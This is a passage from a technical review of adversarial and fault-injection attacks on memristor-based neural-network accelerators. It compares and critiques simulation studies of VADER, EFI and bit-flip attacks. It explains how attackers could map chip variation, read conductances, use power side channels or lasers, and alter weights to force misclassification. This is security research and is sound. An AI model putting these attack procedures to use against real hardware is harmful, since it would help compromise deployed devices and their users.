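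With 500 images, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Simulating 20 chips averages out the differences between fault patterns, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of images. Every setting probably used the same 500 images, which would make comparisons between settings more reliable than the individual figures.

The faults did no noticeable harm on clean images and made ordinary PGD only slightly more effective, much as in Lv and colleagues' MNIST tests. Shang and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10.

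### What one stuck cell does to a paired weight

Consider a weight of +0.4 in a layer whose largest weight is 1. The positive cell of the pair stores 0.4, and the negative cell stays at its minimum conductance, which counts as zero. If one of the two cells sticks, the weight takes one of four values:

| Cell that fails | Stuck at minimum | Stuck at maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cell | 0 | 1 |
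| Negative cell | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The fault is harmless if the negative cell sticks at its minimum, because that is its intended value. If the cell sticks at its maximum, the circuit subtracts 1 from 0.4 and the weight changes sign. For a weight of −0.4, the two cells swap roles and the four results have opposite signs.

In the single-cell model, the same weight of 0.4 would jump to 1 or −1, an error of 0.6 or 1.4. The average error is 1.0 if the two outcomes are equally likely. The four outcomes for the pair have errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0 and 1.0, which average 0.5. The two-to-one ratio holds for every weight. Shang and colleagues conclude that applying a device fault rate directly to the weights overstates how far they move.

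That conclusion depends on whether the fault rate is per cell or per weight. Storing each weight in a pair of cells doubles the number of cells that can fail, so at the same fault rate per cell, about twice as many weights contain a fault. The average error across the network is then the same in both models. The single-cell model overstates the error only if both simulations have the same share of faulty weights.

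Cells stuck at their maximum conductance cause nearly all of the harm. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, so a cell stuck at its minimum conductance either leaves such a weight unchanged or moves it slightly, to zero. A chip whose cells mostly fail at low conductance would therefore give this attack little to exploit, even at a high overall fault rate.

In the simulations, the attack was only slightly weaker against pairs of cells than against single cells. The network still classified 64.1% of images correctly with pairs, compared with 60.5% in the single-cell baseline. The attack weakened more when the attacker used the single-cell model to attack a chip with pairs. An attacker therefore needs to know both which cells have failed and how the circuit combines cells into weights.

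### Conductance spread

The most effective of the five fault models gives every cell a random deviation drawn from a normal distribution and includes no stuck cells. Shang and colleagues report that the attack reduced accuracy under this model to 49.4% in their text but 46.4% in their table. The text describes 49.4% as the worst accuracy under this fault model, so the table's lower figure can't be a different point on the same curve. It may come from a second run or a misprint. The three-point difference is small enough to be sampling error if the two runs used different images.

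The paper's conclusion reports a "49.4% improvement in attack success rate" over the baseline, but 49.4% is the accuracy that remained after the attack. The improvement was 11.1 percentage points if the text is right (60.5 minus 49.4) and 14.1 if the table is right. These correspond to 28% and 36% more misclassified images, respectively.

The standard deviation in the table is 0.005. If this is a fraction of the largest weight, the spread is 0.5%, a tenth of the lower end of the 5 to 10% range that *HARP* treats as representative of measured chips. So small deviations were enough for the attack in simulation. A chip with a more typical spread would have larger deviations to exploit, but it might also classify clean images less accurately, which would make the attack harder to measure.

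Small errors in every weight may help this attack more than large errors in a few because adversarial training can leave an MNIST network with a gradient near zero at many pixels. Stuck cells would restore a gradient only in the filters they affect, whereas conductance spread across all the cells would give some gradient to every filter whose units are active. Shang and colleagues trained their network by the method of Madry and colleagues, so this explanation fits their results better than those of Lv and colleagues, but they did not report the sizes of the gradients either.

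Shang and colleagues also consider conductance spread harder to detect than stuck cells. A scan of the array finds stuck cells quickly, and the chip can switch to spare cells, but comparing every conductance with its intended value takes far longer. An attacker who wants to exploit the spread has to take the same slow measurements of the conductances.

### Faults that cluster, and bits that go missing

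Heat and electric fields affect some parts of an array more than others. Shang and colleagues modelled one pattern with most faults in the middle of each array, as in a stacked chip that is hottest there, and another with most faults at the edges, where the electric field can be stronger. Both patterns had as many faults as the baseline but made the attack less effective, possibly because clustered faults share rows and columns and so affect fewer inputs and filters.

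These two results depend heavily on Shang and colleagues' choice to make the fault rate an exponential function of distance from the centre. Taken literally, their formula changes the rate by a factor of two for every cell of distance, which would put nearly all the faults in a small part of a large array. Real temperature differences across a chip would probably produce a more gradual pattern, with results closer to the baseline.

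In the reduced-precision model, the attacker creates the errors. Some designs split one weight across several low-precision cells. For example, a six-bit weight can be stored in three two-bit cells whose values are multiplied by 16, 4 and 1, so a weight of 45 (out of 63) is stored as $2 \times 16 + 3 \times 4 + 1$. To save energy, such a chip may be able to switch off the cells that hold the least significant bits. An attacker who gains control of this feature can turn 45 into 44 by switching off the last cell, or into 32 by switching off the last two.

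With precision reduced to three bits, the network still classified 67.2% of images correctly, so this attack was weaker than the baseline attack on stuck cells. Shang and colleagues nevertheless call it promising. Its main advantage may be that an attacker who knows the weights can calculate how removing the last bits changes them, without measuring anything. However, the attacker must control the chip's power circuits, and with that much access may have simpler ways to cause errors.

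### Why faults near the input matter most

For their last fault model, Shang and colleagues placed faults in only some of the layers. Faults in the two convolutional layers near the input made the attack about as effective as faults throughout the network, although at equal fault rates those layers would contain only about 0.94% of the faults. Faults in the fully connected layers near the output, which hold 99.06% of the network's parameters, helped the attacker much less.

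Shang and colleagues explain this by the number of layers that follow. An error near the input can grow as it passes through the rest of the network, while an error near the output has few layers left to pass through. A convolutional layer also applies each weight at many positions in the image, so one wrong weight changes many intermediate values. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per image.

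The gradient difference suggests a further reason. In the two-layer example by Lv and colleagues, a deviation $\theta_2$ in the second layer affects the gradient at the input through the term

$$W_1^T \left( f'(y_1') \odot \theta_2^T e' \right)$$

If the first layer has no faults, this term is the only one left. It is zero wherever the first-layer units are off, because $f'(y_1')$ is zero there, and it is small wherever the weights in $W_1$ are small. Both conditions are common in the kind of MNIST network that Madry and colleagues described. Faults in later layers would then barely affect the gradient difference, and the attacker would have almost nothing to guide the choice of pixels. If this is the main reason, the advantage of faults near the input is partly specific to this attack and this kind of training, and faults in later layers might be more useful for other attacks.

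The layer result could let an attacker measure only the cells in the convolutional layers. These layers hold 0.94% of the parameters, so reading them takes roughly a hundredth of the time needed to read every cell. But when Shang and colleagues told the attacker about the faults in only some layers of a chip that had faults in every layer, the attack became weaker, because the attacker's copy of the deployed model was wrong.

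They suggest that an attacker could create the required faults by heating the part of the chip that stores the first layers, for instance with infrared light. This would be cheaper than a laser that targets single cells. Their simulations assume the faults, however, and do not model how much heat would produce them. Their results also show that faults concentrated in one part of an array weaken the attack, so an attacker would have to heat the arrays that hold the first layers fairly evenly, without affecting the rest.

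### More pixels, smaller changes

To avoid the broken strokes that the original attack left in the digits, Shang and colleagues allowed 20 changed pixels but limited how far each could move. They tested several limits on the baseline fault model:

| Largest change per pixel | Pixels | Accuracy after the attack | Average total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (original attack) | 10 | 60.5% | 4.1 |
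| 0.1 | 20 | 77.9% | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 69.4% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 57.7% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 50.8% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 45.1% | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40.8% | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 40.7% | 6.4 |

The last column appears to be the sum of the changes to all the altered pixels, averaged over the images, because no single pixel could change by more than 1.

The first layer's thresholds, at about 0.3 and 0.7, may explain why such small changes work. PGD can raise a black pixel to 0.3, about as far as it can go without affecting the network's output, and a further 0.1 or 0.2 then takes it past the threshold. This would also explain why the results stop improving at 0.6 to 0.7, since adding 0.7 to a pixel at 0.3 makes it fully white.

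The explanation assumes that the attack starts from a PGD image, as Shang and colleagues state when they describe their set-up. Elsewhere they write that the algorithm starts from a clean image. The PGD start is more plausible, because changes of 0.1 to 20 pixels of a clean image would stay well within the range that adversarial training protects, and accuracy would probably not have fallen to 77.9%.

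Different limits succeeded on different images, so Shang and colleagues also let the attacker try more than one. An attacker who used either the original attack or 20 changes of up to 0.35 reduced accuracy from 60.5% to 43.3%. Five attempts, adding limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, reduced it to 40.6%. The average total change stayed at about 4. They then repeated the five attempts with three of the other fault models:

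| Fault model | Original attack | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck cells, one cell per weight | 60.5% | 40.6% |
| Stuck cells, two cells per weight | 64.1% | 48.2% |
| Conductance spread | 46.4% | 38.0% |
| Precision reduced to three bits | 67.2% | 56.2% |

Part of this gain comes from the extra attempts. Interpolating between the limits of 0.4 and 0.5 in the first table gives a rough estimate of 47% accuracy after a single attempt with a total change of 4.1. Spreading the change over more pixels therefore accounts for roughly 13 of the 20 points on the baseline model, and choosing the best of several attempts accounts for the other 6 or 7. A real attacker with a software copy of the chip could make that choice before submitting an image. For a fair comparison of the algorithms, however, the original attack should also have had several attempts, for example from different PGD starting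 points.

The claim that the new images are less noticeable needs a similar qualification. In the example images that Shang and colleagues show, each pixel can change by at most 0.2, and the strokes are unbroken. With that limit alone, the attack left 69.4% of images correctly classified, so it was weaker than the original. The five attempts that reached 40.6% include the original attack with its unrestricted changes, so some of those successes presumably have the same broken strokes.

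### Explaining the gap to VADER's near-100% success

The strongest attack by Shang and colleagues made the network misclassify 62% of the images, while Lv and colleagues reported a success rate of almost 100% on the same dataset. Their different definitions of success explain very little of this gap. If Shang and colleagues' network classified about 98.7% of clean images correctly, as Lv and colleagues' reference model did, the 62% would become 60.7 points under Shang and colleagues' definition.

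The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Lv and colleagues | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Cites the FGSM paper | PGD, as in Madry and colleagues |
| Hardware-aware training | Yes | None described |
| Parameters with faults | Weights and biases (2021 version) | Weights only |
| Test images | 10,000 | 500 |
| Images misclassified | Nearly 100% | 33–62% |

Shang and colleagues cite the biases and the training method as reasons to expect different results. A bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs, can have a large effect on this attack. A unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.3 stays off until its pixel exceeds 0.3. If a fault raises the bias above zero, the unit responds to every pixel value, and the attacker has a usable gradient again. A convolutional filter applies the same bias at every position, so one such fault could give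 the attacker a gradient across the whole image. Biases are subject to the same device faults as the weights if the chip stores them in the crossbar, but not if it adds them in digital circuits.

But a network has few biases. At a fault rate of 1%, a layer with 32 filters would have at least one faulty bias on only about 28% of chips, so stuck biases alone can't easily explain a success rate near 100% at low fault rates. Biases could explain more of it if the fault rate were high, or if every bias deviated a little, as it might under the broader variation model in Lv and colleagues' 2023 paper.

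The difference in adversarial training could matter as much. Training against a one-step attack often leaves a network open to stronger attacks, so Lv and colleagues may have had an easier target. Hardware-aware training should make a network harder to attack, since it reduces sensitivity to the deviations that VADER relies on. The step size and number of steps also affect any attack of this kind, but neither group reports enough to compare them. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so the cause of the gap remains unknown. The results by Shang and colleagues do show that the gradient difference does not always give near-total success, even on MNIST.

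Schott and colleagues' Pointwise Attack is a more demanding comparison. It uses no faults, yet changing 12 pixels was enough to reduce the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network to 0%. Shang and colleagues used the same kind of training and gave their attacker a PGD image, full knowledge of the faults and ten unrestricted pixels, but the network still classified 60.5% of the images correctly. The two networks are not identical, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the search for pixels, rather than the network's robustness, limited the attack.

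Shang and colleagues compared their attack only with PGD. They didn't test PGD\* (the control that Lv and colleagues built from the reference gradient) or an attack that follows the deployed model's gradient. Their algorithm chooses pixels using the gradient difference, which is zero without faults, so its success depends on the faults. But another attack that changes the same number of pixels might have done as well or better without any knowledge of the faults. The results therefore rank the fault models by how much they help this algorithm, but don't measure how much less secure the faults make the network.

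### Related attacks since 2022

McLemore, Sunbury and colleagues (2023) also linked adversarial attacks to the imperfections of RRAM devices in *Exploiting device-level non-idealities for adversarial attacks on ReRAM-based neural networks*. Lammie and colleagues group the paper with those of Shang and colleagues and Lv and colleagues as proposals for generating adversarial examples from these imperfections. Their November 2024 remark about the lack of tests on real hardware also applies to this paper.

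Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, reviewed research published up to June 2026 on brain-inspired hardware, including memristor chips. They found that the evidence for fault-injection attacks still came mainly from simulations and isolated prototypes. They also describe an attack by Merkel and Su (2025) that uses a crossbar's power consumption to craft misleading inputs. Power consumption reveals how sensitive the network's loss is to its inputs, so the attacker doesn't need the training data. The attack uses electrical measurements instead of the variation map, and its results also come from simulation.

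Other attackers would create deviations instead of looking for natural ones. *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) simulated a laser aimed at the cells of a large crossbar. The light produces extra current, which changes the output. Rahman and Burleson used these changes to infer the stored weights with up to 99.7% accuracy, and they could alter targeted weights by about 143%. A reduction of that size would turn a weight of +0.4 into about −0.17, a sign change like the one caused by a cell stuck at its maximum, though smaller. The laser would give an attacker control over where the errors occur, but it would require physical access and specialised equipment.

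Device variation can also affect attacks on privacy. In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack that reconstructs typical examples of what a network learned to recognise. They used spiking networks, in which a neuron sends a pulse once its accumulated input reaches a threshold. The attack averages the gradient over many random samples of the hardware's behaviour, a technique called expectation over transformation, rather than relying on one fixed variation map. It can therefore also handle noise that changes from one reading to the next.

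At comparable accuracy, shifts in the neurons' thresholds made the reconstructed images up to 51.8% more similar to the originals, on a standard measure of image structure. Noise in the weights instead reduced the leakage. A firing threshold in a spiking network acts much like a bias in an ordinary one, so the privacy results are another reason to test bias faults separately from weight faults. However, a deviation that helps reconstruct training data may not help cause a misclassification, and vice versa.

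## Using variation to reduce the number of weights an attacker must change

EFI ("enhanced fault injection"), the second attack that Lv and colleagues described, changes a few of the chip's stored weights, whereas VADER changes its inputs. The attacker wants the network to give one chosen image a chosen label and classify all other images as before. Each weight change takes time and adds to the risk of detection, so papers on such attacks compare how many changes each attack needs. Lv and colleagues argue that a chip's existing errors contribute to the attack, so the attacker needs to change far fewer weights.

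### The greedy search

As in VADER, the attacker starts from a variation map and a software copy of the deployed model. The attacker also decides which layers to alter and sets a step size for each. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Run the chosen image through the deployed model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight in each target layer.
2. In each target layer, add the weight with the largest gradient to the set of weights that may change.
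3. Adjust all the weights in these sets by gradient steps until the loss stops changing.

The search ends when the deployed model gives the image the chosen label. The search is greedy because it picks the most promising weight in each round and never drops an earlier choice. With two target layers, each round adds two weights, so an attack that changes 40 weights takes about 20 rounds.

Suppose the final layer gives the correct class a score of 4.0 and the attacker's chosen class a score of 2.8. The unit that responds most strongly to the image has an output of 2. Raising the chosen class's weight from that unit by just over 0.6 would close the gap of 1.2 and change the label. If the weight reaches the top of its range after rising by 0.4, a gap of 0.4 remains. The attacker can close it by lowering the correct class's weight from the same unit by just over 0.2. Images that barely activate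 this unit keep almost the same scores, so a few weight changes can change one image's label without affecting most others.

The search does not directly protect the network's accuracy on other images. EFI instead relies on changing few weights by small amounts, and Lv and colleagues warn that large steps would damage accuracy. Their pseudocode also moves the weights by gradient ascent without specifying which label the loss refers to. Raising the loss for the correct label would cause some misclassification, but not necessarily the one the attacker wants. To get the chosen label, the attacker should lower the loss for that label.

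### The comparison with older attacks

Lv and colleagues averaged EFI's results over 100 randomly sampled test images and labels, using the same simulated chips as for VADER. They compared it with three attacks from 2017 and 2019:

| Attack | Parameters changed, MNIST | Accuracy lost, MNIST (points) | Parameters changed, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bias attack | not given | not given | 1 | 24.4 |
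| Gradient descent attack | 1,170 | 3.86 | 198 | 2.35 |
| Fault sneaking attack | >1,026 | 0.80 | >1,026 | 1.0 |
| EFI, layers 1 and 2 | 160 | 3.0 | 30 | 4.1 |
| EFI, layers 3 and 4 | 40 | 0.50 | 68 | 4.8 |
| EFI, last two layers | 40 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.9 |

The single-bias attack described in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) raises the output-layer bias of the chosen class. This adds the same amount to that class's score on every image, which explains the large loss of accuracy. The gradient descent attack changes many parameters and then removes the smallest changes. The attack in *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) minimises the number of changed parameters while keeping a set of other images correctly labelled.

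EFI on the last two layers has the best figures in the table, except that the single-bias attack changes only one parameter. Its accuracy loss of 0.50 points still means about 50 extra errors in 10,000 MNIST images to produce the one error the attacker wanted. Lv and colleagues report changing more than 95% fewer parameters than the gradient descent and fault sneaking attacks. That holds for three of the four comparisons, but the reduction is 90% against the gradient descent attack on CIFAR-10 (20 parameters instead of 198).

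The older attacks' figures probably don't come from the simulated chips. The four accuracy losses for the gradient descent and fault sneaking attacks are identical to those that Zhao and colleagues published for ordinary software networks, which had a different architecture and reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 79.5% on CIFAR-10. The parameter count of 1,026 also appears in their paper, but only for MNIST, and it comes from a run that held nine other images fixed. The loss of 0.80 points comes from a run that held 999 fixed. With 49 images fixed, their MNIST network's accuracy fell to 85.2%, so the run with nine probably lost far more than 0.80 points. The table therefore combines the parameter count from one run with the accuracy loss from another, and also uses the MNIST count for CIFAR-10.

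The number of weights an attacker must change also depends heavily on what the attacker tries to preserve. When Zhao and colleagues didn't require other images to keep their classifications, they could change the classification of an MNIST image by modifying 222 parameters in the last layer, or only two if they modified only biases. EFI doesn't have this requirement either, so these counts are closer comparisons for its search than 1,026, although no accuracy figures accompany them.

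The differences between EFI's own rows are more reliable, because Lv and colleagues ran all of them on the same networks. Changes near the output did less damage to other images. On MNIST, the results for layers 3 and 4 are identical to those for the last two layers, presumably because LeNet has only four layers with weights and these are the same two. In a similar pattern, Zhao and colleagues needed 14,016 changes in the first fully connected layer to attack one MNIST image, 5,390 in the second and 222 in the last. For VADER-style attacks, Shang and colleagues instead found faults near the input most useful. An attacker who alters weights wants to affect a single decision, but an early convolutional weight influences nearly everything computed after it.

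### Why the attack "failed" without variation

Lv and colleagues also ran EFI on a network without variation. Their table lists the result on both datasets as "failed", and they conclude that EFI depends on the chip's variation. Their argument relies mostly on this control, which is hard to interpret.

Variation can't be necessary for such an attack in general. Let $h_j$ be the inputs to the final layer for the chosen image, and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight the hardware can store. The attacker can set each of the chosen class's weights to $+w_{\max}$ where $h_j$ is positive and to $-w_{\max}$ where it is negative. Leaving biases aside, the class then has the score

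$$z_t = w_{\max} \sum_j |h_j|$$

No class can score higher than this, and another class can match it only if its weights are already at the same extremes. An attacker who can freely change the last layer can therefore always redirect a single image, even on perfect hardware.

Such an attack also doesn't need many weight changes. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pursued the same goal on 8-bit networks in software, with no device variation. It altered only the last layer's weights for the correct and the chosen class, and used an optimisation method to select the bits. On a CIFAR-10 network, all 1,000 attacks succeeded, with an average of 5.57 flipped bits. Each flip alters at most one weight, so on average these attacks changed fewer weights than the 20 that EFI needed.

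However, their attack reduced accuracy on other images by 3.96 points, compared with 0.9 for EFI. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by half its full range, whereas EFI adjusts weights gradually. The networks also differ in size and training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Bai and colleagues needed 7.37 flips and lost only 0.09 points, so an attack can combine few flips with a small loss of accuracy without using variation.

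They also re-ran the older attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network. The gradient descent attack needed about 27 flips and had a success rate of 99.8%, while the fault sneaking attack needed about 186 flips and had a success rate of 98.9%. These counts are far below those in Lv and colleagues' table, which shows how much the number of flips depends on the network and implementation.

Nothing in EFI's algorithm explains why it failed on perfect hardware. Unlike VADER, EFI uses the ordinary gradient of the network it attacks, which doesn't vanish when there are no deviations. Its pseudocode also stops only when the attack succeeds, so some limit outside the pseudocode must have caused the failure, but Lv and colleagues don't specify one.

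They may have capped the number of changed weights. If the cap was close to the number EFI usually changes on the chip, an attack that "failed" on perfect hardware might have needed ten times as many changes, or only a few more. They may instead have kept the steps small to protect accuracy, so that the loss levelled off before the label changed. With 8-bit weights, rounding can also cancel a very small step.

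A third possibility is that variation helps the search get started by increasing its gradient. This could happen if EFI raises the loss for the correct label, because the gradient is then proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives that label. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient is a thousandth of its largest possible size, and the search may stop almost at once. Device errors that made the network slightly less confident would increase the gradient. An attacker who used the loss for the chosen label wouldn't need variation to get started.

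The description of the control could also mean that Lv and colleagues found the weight changes on the chip and then applied them to the reference model. In that case, failure would be unsurprising, because EFI stops as soon as the label changes. This leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different network could easily give it the original label.

There is also reason to doubt that variation would help the attacker so consistently. The attacker doesn't choose the chip's errors, and the images and labels in this test were random, so the errors should push an image towards the chosen label about as often as away from it. They might still reduce the correct class's lead on average, because training adjusted the weights to make that lead large. But on MNIST the simulated chip was as accurate as the reference model on clean images and almost as accurate on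 adversarial ones. A reduction large enough to explain the difference between near-certain success and complete failure would probably have made the chip noticeably less accurate on MNIST.

A better control would run EFI on the same trained weights with and without deviations, continue both searches until the label changes, and report the number of changes and the accuracy lost. If the network with deviations needed 40 changes and the one without needed 400, variation would explain the difference. Until someone reports such a comparison, the EFI results show that a few weight changes can alter how a simulated chip classifies an image, but not that variation keeps the number small.

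### Physical access, and faults that the attacker creates

Attacks on weights assume much more access than attacks on inputs. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows where every parameter sits in memory and can set it to any valid value. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, a 2022 extension of their earlier work, Bai, Wu and colleagues assume full access to the device's memory. Lv and colleagues use the number of changed parameters as a stand-in for the effort an attack takes and don't simulate a physical way of changing them.

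On an RRAM chip, the attacker would have to set particular cells to particular conductances. Someone who controls the chip's programming circuits can do that, but could also rewrite the whole network, so changing a thousand fewer weights would mainly help the attacker avoid detection, for instance by periodic checks of the stored weights. The attacker may also have to change more cells than weights. If a chip splits each 8-bit weight across four two-bit cells, changing 40 weights could mean reprogramming 160 cells, or more if it also uses pairs. Since EFI stops just past the boundary, the usual programming error could undo the attack. Bai and colleagues guard against small errors by requiring the chosen class to win by a set margin.

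A laser offers less control. Rahman and Burleson consider it impractical to target individual cells in a large array, so their attacker uses a beam 1 to 50 micrometres wide that hits several neighbouring cells. They report a 143% rise in resistance, from 138 to 336 ohms, which lowers the conductance by about 59%. A weight of 0.4 stored in one cell of a pair would therefore shrink to about 0.16 but keep its sign.

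EFI adds its changes to deviations already in the chip, whereas other attacks create all the faults they use. In *NeuroHammer* (2021), Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues simulated an attacker who writes to one cell repeatedly until its heat makes a neighbouring cell switch. Their device model has no random variation, and Sorrentino and colleagues note that measurements on a physical crossbar are still missing. In *PHANTOM* (2026), Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues consider a chip shared by several customers, where one customer's workload heats the cells until their conductances drift and the other customers' networks make errors. That attack degrades service without aiming for a chosen label. Neither attack needs a variation map. NeuroHammer might let an EFI attacker alter cells without access to the programming circuits, but it switches a cell between its low and high states, which is much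 cruder than the gradual adjustments that EFI calculates.

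## What the attacker must measure, and whether the attack carries over to other chips

To use VADER or EFI, a real attacker would have to collect the network's architecture, its trained weights, and the variation map of the chip under attack. EFI also needs a way to rewrite cells. In most published simulations, the attacker has a complete and exact map. In tests by Shang and colleagues, an attacker who knew the faults in only some layers did worse. The threat to real devices therefore depends on how hard a map is to make, how long it stays accurate, and whether a map of one chip helps in attacking another.

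### Ways of making a variation map

A memory test finds stuck cells. The attacker writes a low value to every cell and reads it back, then does the same with a high value. A cell that gives the same reading both times is stuck. The test requires write access and erases the network. The attacker then has to program the weights again, which gives every working cell a new programming error. The test therefore can't map the smaller deviations of the network that was on the chip beforehand.

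The attacker can read the conductances directly without overwriting the network. To do this, the attacker applies a voltage to one row, keeps the other rows at zero, and records the current in every column. Repeating this for each row of a 256 by 256 crossbar measures all 65,536 conductances in 256 steps. The attacker then subtracts the values that the trained weights call for to get the deviations. This requires control of the row voltages and access to the raw column readings, which users of a finished product would not normally have. The chip's own controller has this access because it reads cells back while programming them. An attacker who obtained the manufacturer's programming records might not have to measure anything, if the records include a reading taken after the conductances had relaxed.

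An attacker who can only record what goes into and out of a layer can estimate its weights instead. Lammie and colleagues did this on their phase-change chip by solving a least-squares problem for each crossbar:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{\hat{G}} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left\| \hat{G} x_b - \tilde{y}_b \right\|^2$$

Here $x_b$ is the $b$-th recorded input, $\tilde{y}_b$ is the output the crossbar produced from it, and $\hat{G}$ is the weight matrix that best fits all $B$ pairs. Suppose a column has two cells. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts produce 13 microamperes, and inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts produce 9.5. Only conductances of 55 and 20 µS fit both readings. If the trained values were 50 and 20 µS, the map shows an error of +5 µS in the first cell.

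Real readings contain noise, so the attacker needs more of them than there are unknowns. Lammie and colleagues ran 2,000 multiplications on each crossbar, with random inputs from a clipped normal distribution. If every output has random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the inputs are independent with standard deviation $s$, the error in each estimated weight is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{B-n}}$$

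for a crossbar with $n$ rows. With 2,000 inputs and 256 rows, this is about $\sigma/(42s)$. Spending the same 2,000 readings on one row at a time would give each row about eight readings, and an error of about $\sigma/(2.8v)$ at a row voltage of $v$. If $s$ is a third of $v$, the random inputs are about five times as precise. They have this advantage only over noise that arises after the currents have been summed. Noise from the cells themselves grows with the number of active rows, and the two methods are then about equally precise.

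The estimate combines the two cells of a pair into one effective weight, and it includes any wiring loss that behaves like a change in the weights. This estimate is enough to attack the deployed model without a reference model. Lammie and colleagues did this by running each image through the chip and using the estimated weights to compute the gradient for PGD.

Lammie and colleagues recorded each layer's inputs and outputs through the chip's own software. They suggest that an outsider could probe the voltages at the converters or use a side channel (a physical signal, such as power consumption, that reveals something about the computation). The outsider wouldn't need to choose the inputs, because the formula also works on data recorded during normal operation. But normal data are less informative than random inputs. If two inputs to a layer always rise and fall together, the outsider can't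 tell which of the two cells is wrong, and if an input is always zero, the recordings contain no information about its cells, which an adversarial image may activate.

### How long a map stays accurate

Read noise limits how precise the attacker's initial map can be. Averaging readings helps, but random telegraph noise can keep a cell at one level for a while, so a hundred readings in quick succession may contain much less information than a hundred spread over a day.

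After that, drift makes the map less accurate. Published measurements allow a rough estimate of how fast. The relaxation on NeuRRAM had a standard deviation of 2.8 µS, and the drift that Renaudineau and colleagues measured over 90 days corresponds to one of about 1.8 µS if the movements follow a normal distribution. If a chip had both properties, and the later movements were unrelated to the original errors, the correlation between a 90-day-old map and the true deviations would be

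$$\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{2.8^2 + 1.8^2}} \approx 0.84$$

A map like this would still be useful after three months. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker because Renaudineau and colleagues used a programming method that reduces drift.

Reprogramming the chip, for instance to install an updated network, immediately makes a map of programming errors useless. Stuck cells remain where they were. Errors in the converters that turn column currents into numbers also remain, because they come from the manufacture of the transistors.

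The chip's conductances also drift during the attack, which takes time because the chip can't process the steps of PGD in parallel. Lammie and colleagues recommend estimating the weights again rather than reprogramming the chip after each adversarial example. Because the attack was slow, they ran it on only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images.

### What power measurements reveal

Power consumption is the most studied side channel, and some information is easy to get from it. In *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) worked out a network's architecture from simulated traces of a chip's power use over time. They could still identify the analogue computation in the traces after adding noise and lowering the sampling rate.

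Recovering the weights is harder. In a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, Sapui (2026) simulated this attack on RRAM and other memories. For each guess at a stored value, the attacker predicts how the power should vary with the input, then keeps the guess whose prediction correlates best with the traces. In a test on an 8-bit secret key, the attack on RRAM needed 211 traces on average over ten simulated chips, compared with 322 for SRAM, a conventional memory.

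For neural networks, Sapui estimated the number of traces needed from the correlation $\rho$, as $N \approx 25/\rho^2$. In a three-layer RRAM network, this gave 517 traces for the first layer, 866 for the second and 1,737 for the third. Deeper layers need more traces because the activation function compresses the signal and all the layers share one power supply.

Sapui argues that device variation does not protect the weights. The stored conductances stay the same from one query to the next, so an attacker can repeat a query and average away the noise. Distortions specific to one chip also persist, so the attacker can learn them in advance and allow for them. This is a good argument against relying on variation for secrecy. Sapui also attributes the leak to variation itself, but the dissertation's simulations can't establish this because they all include variation, leaving no perfect chip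 for comparison. In Sapui's model of power consumption, the intended conductances also contribute to the signal, so power traces would probably reveal weights even on a chip without any errors.

The attack also does not produce a variation map, which consists of the small departures from the values that the designers meant to store. It chooses between candidate values for a weight, so it recovers the intended value. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of traces. If a typical deviation were a tenth of the gap between two candidates, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many traces to measure it, or some 50,000 for the first layer instead of 517.

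Results for digital hardware are more discouraging for the attacker. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker who observes the leaked signal without noise. The attacker needed 5,000 traces to copy an eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy, and 20,000 for an 11-layer network. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 traces were not enough. At a realistic noise level, the first layer alone took more than ten million. One cause of the difficulty is floating-point rounding, which does not occur in an analogue crossbar. Another is that the data vary less in deeper layers, which would also hamper least-squares estimation from normal operation. Sapui's figures are far lower, but the results do not necessarily conflict, because a crossbar's current depends directly on its weights.

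Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering a whole network's exact weights under realistic conditions is still an open problem, but that an approximate copy is much easier to get and may be good enough for making adversarial examples. That makes ordinary attacks a real danger, but VADER would gain little from such a copy because the copying errors would be mixed up with the chip's deviations.

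### An attack made on one chip and tried on another

If adversarial examples carried over between chips, an attacker could measure one device and use the results against others. Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021) tested this in *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, using simulated chips that differ in their converters. Each converter compares a column's current with a series of reference levels, and small manufacturing differences shift those levels by an amount that stays fixed for the life of the chip. Huang and colleagues varied the converters because repeated programming can reduce errors in memory cells but can't correct a converter.

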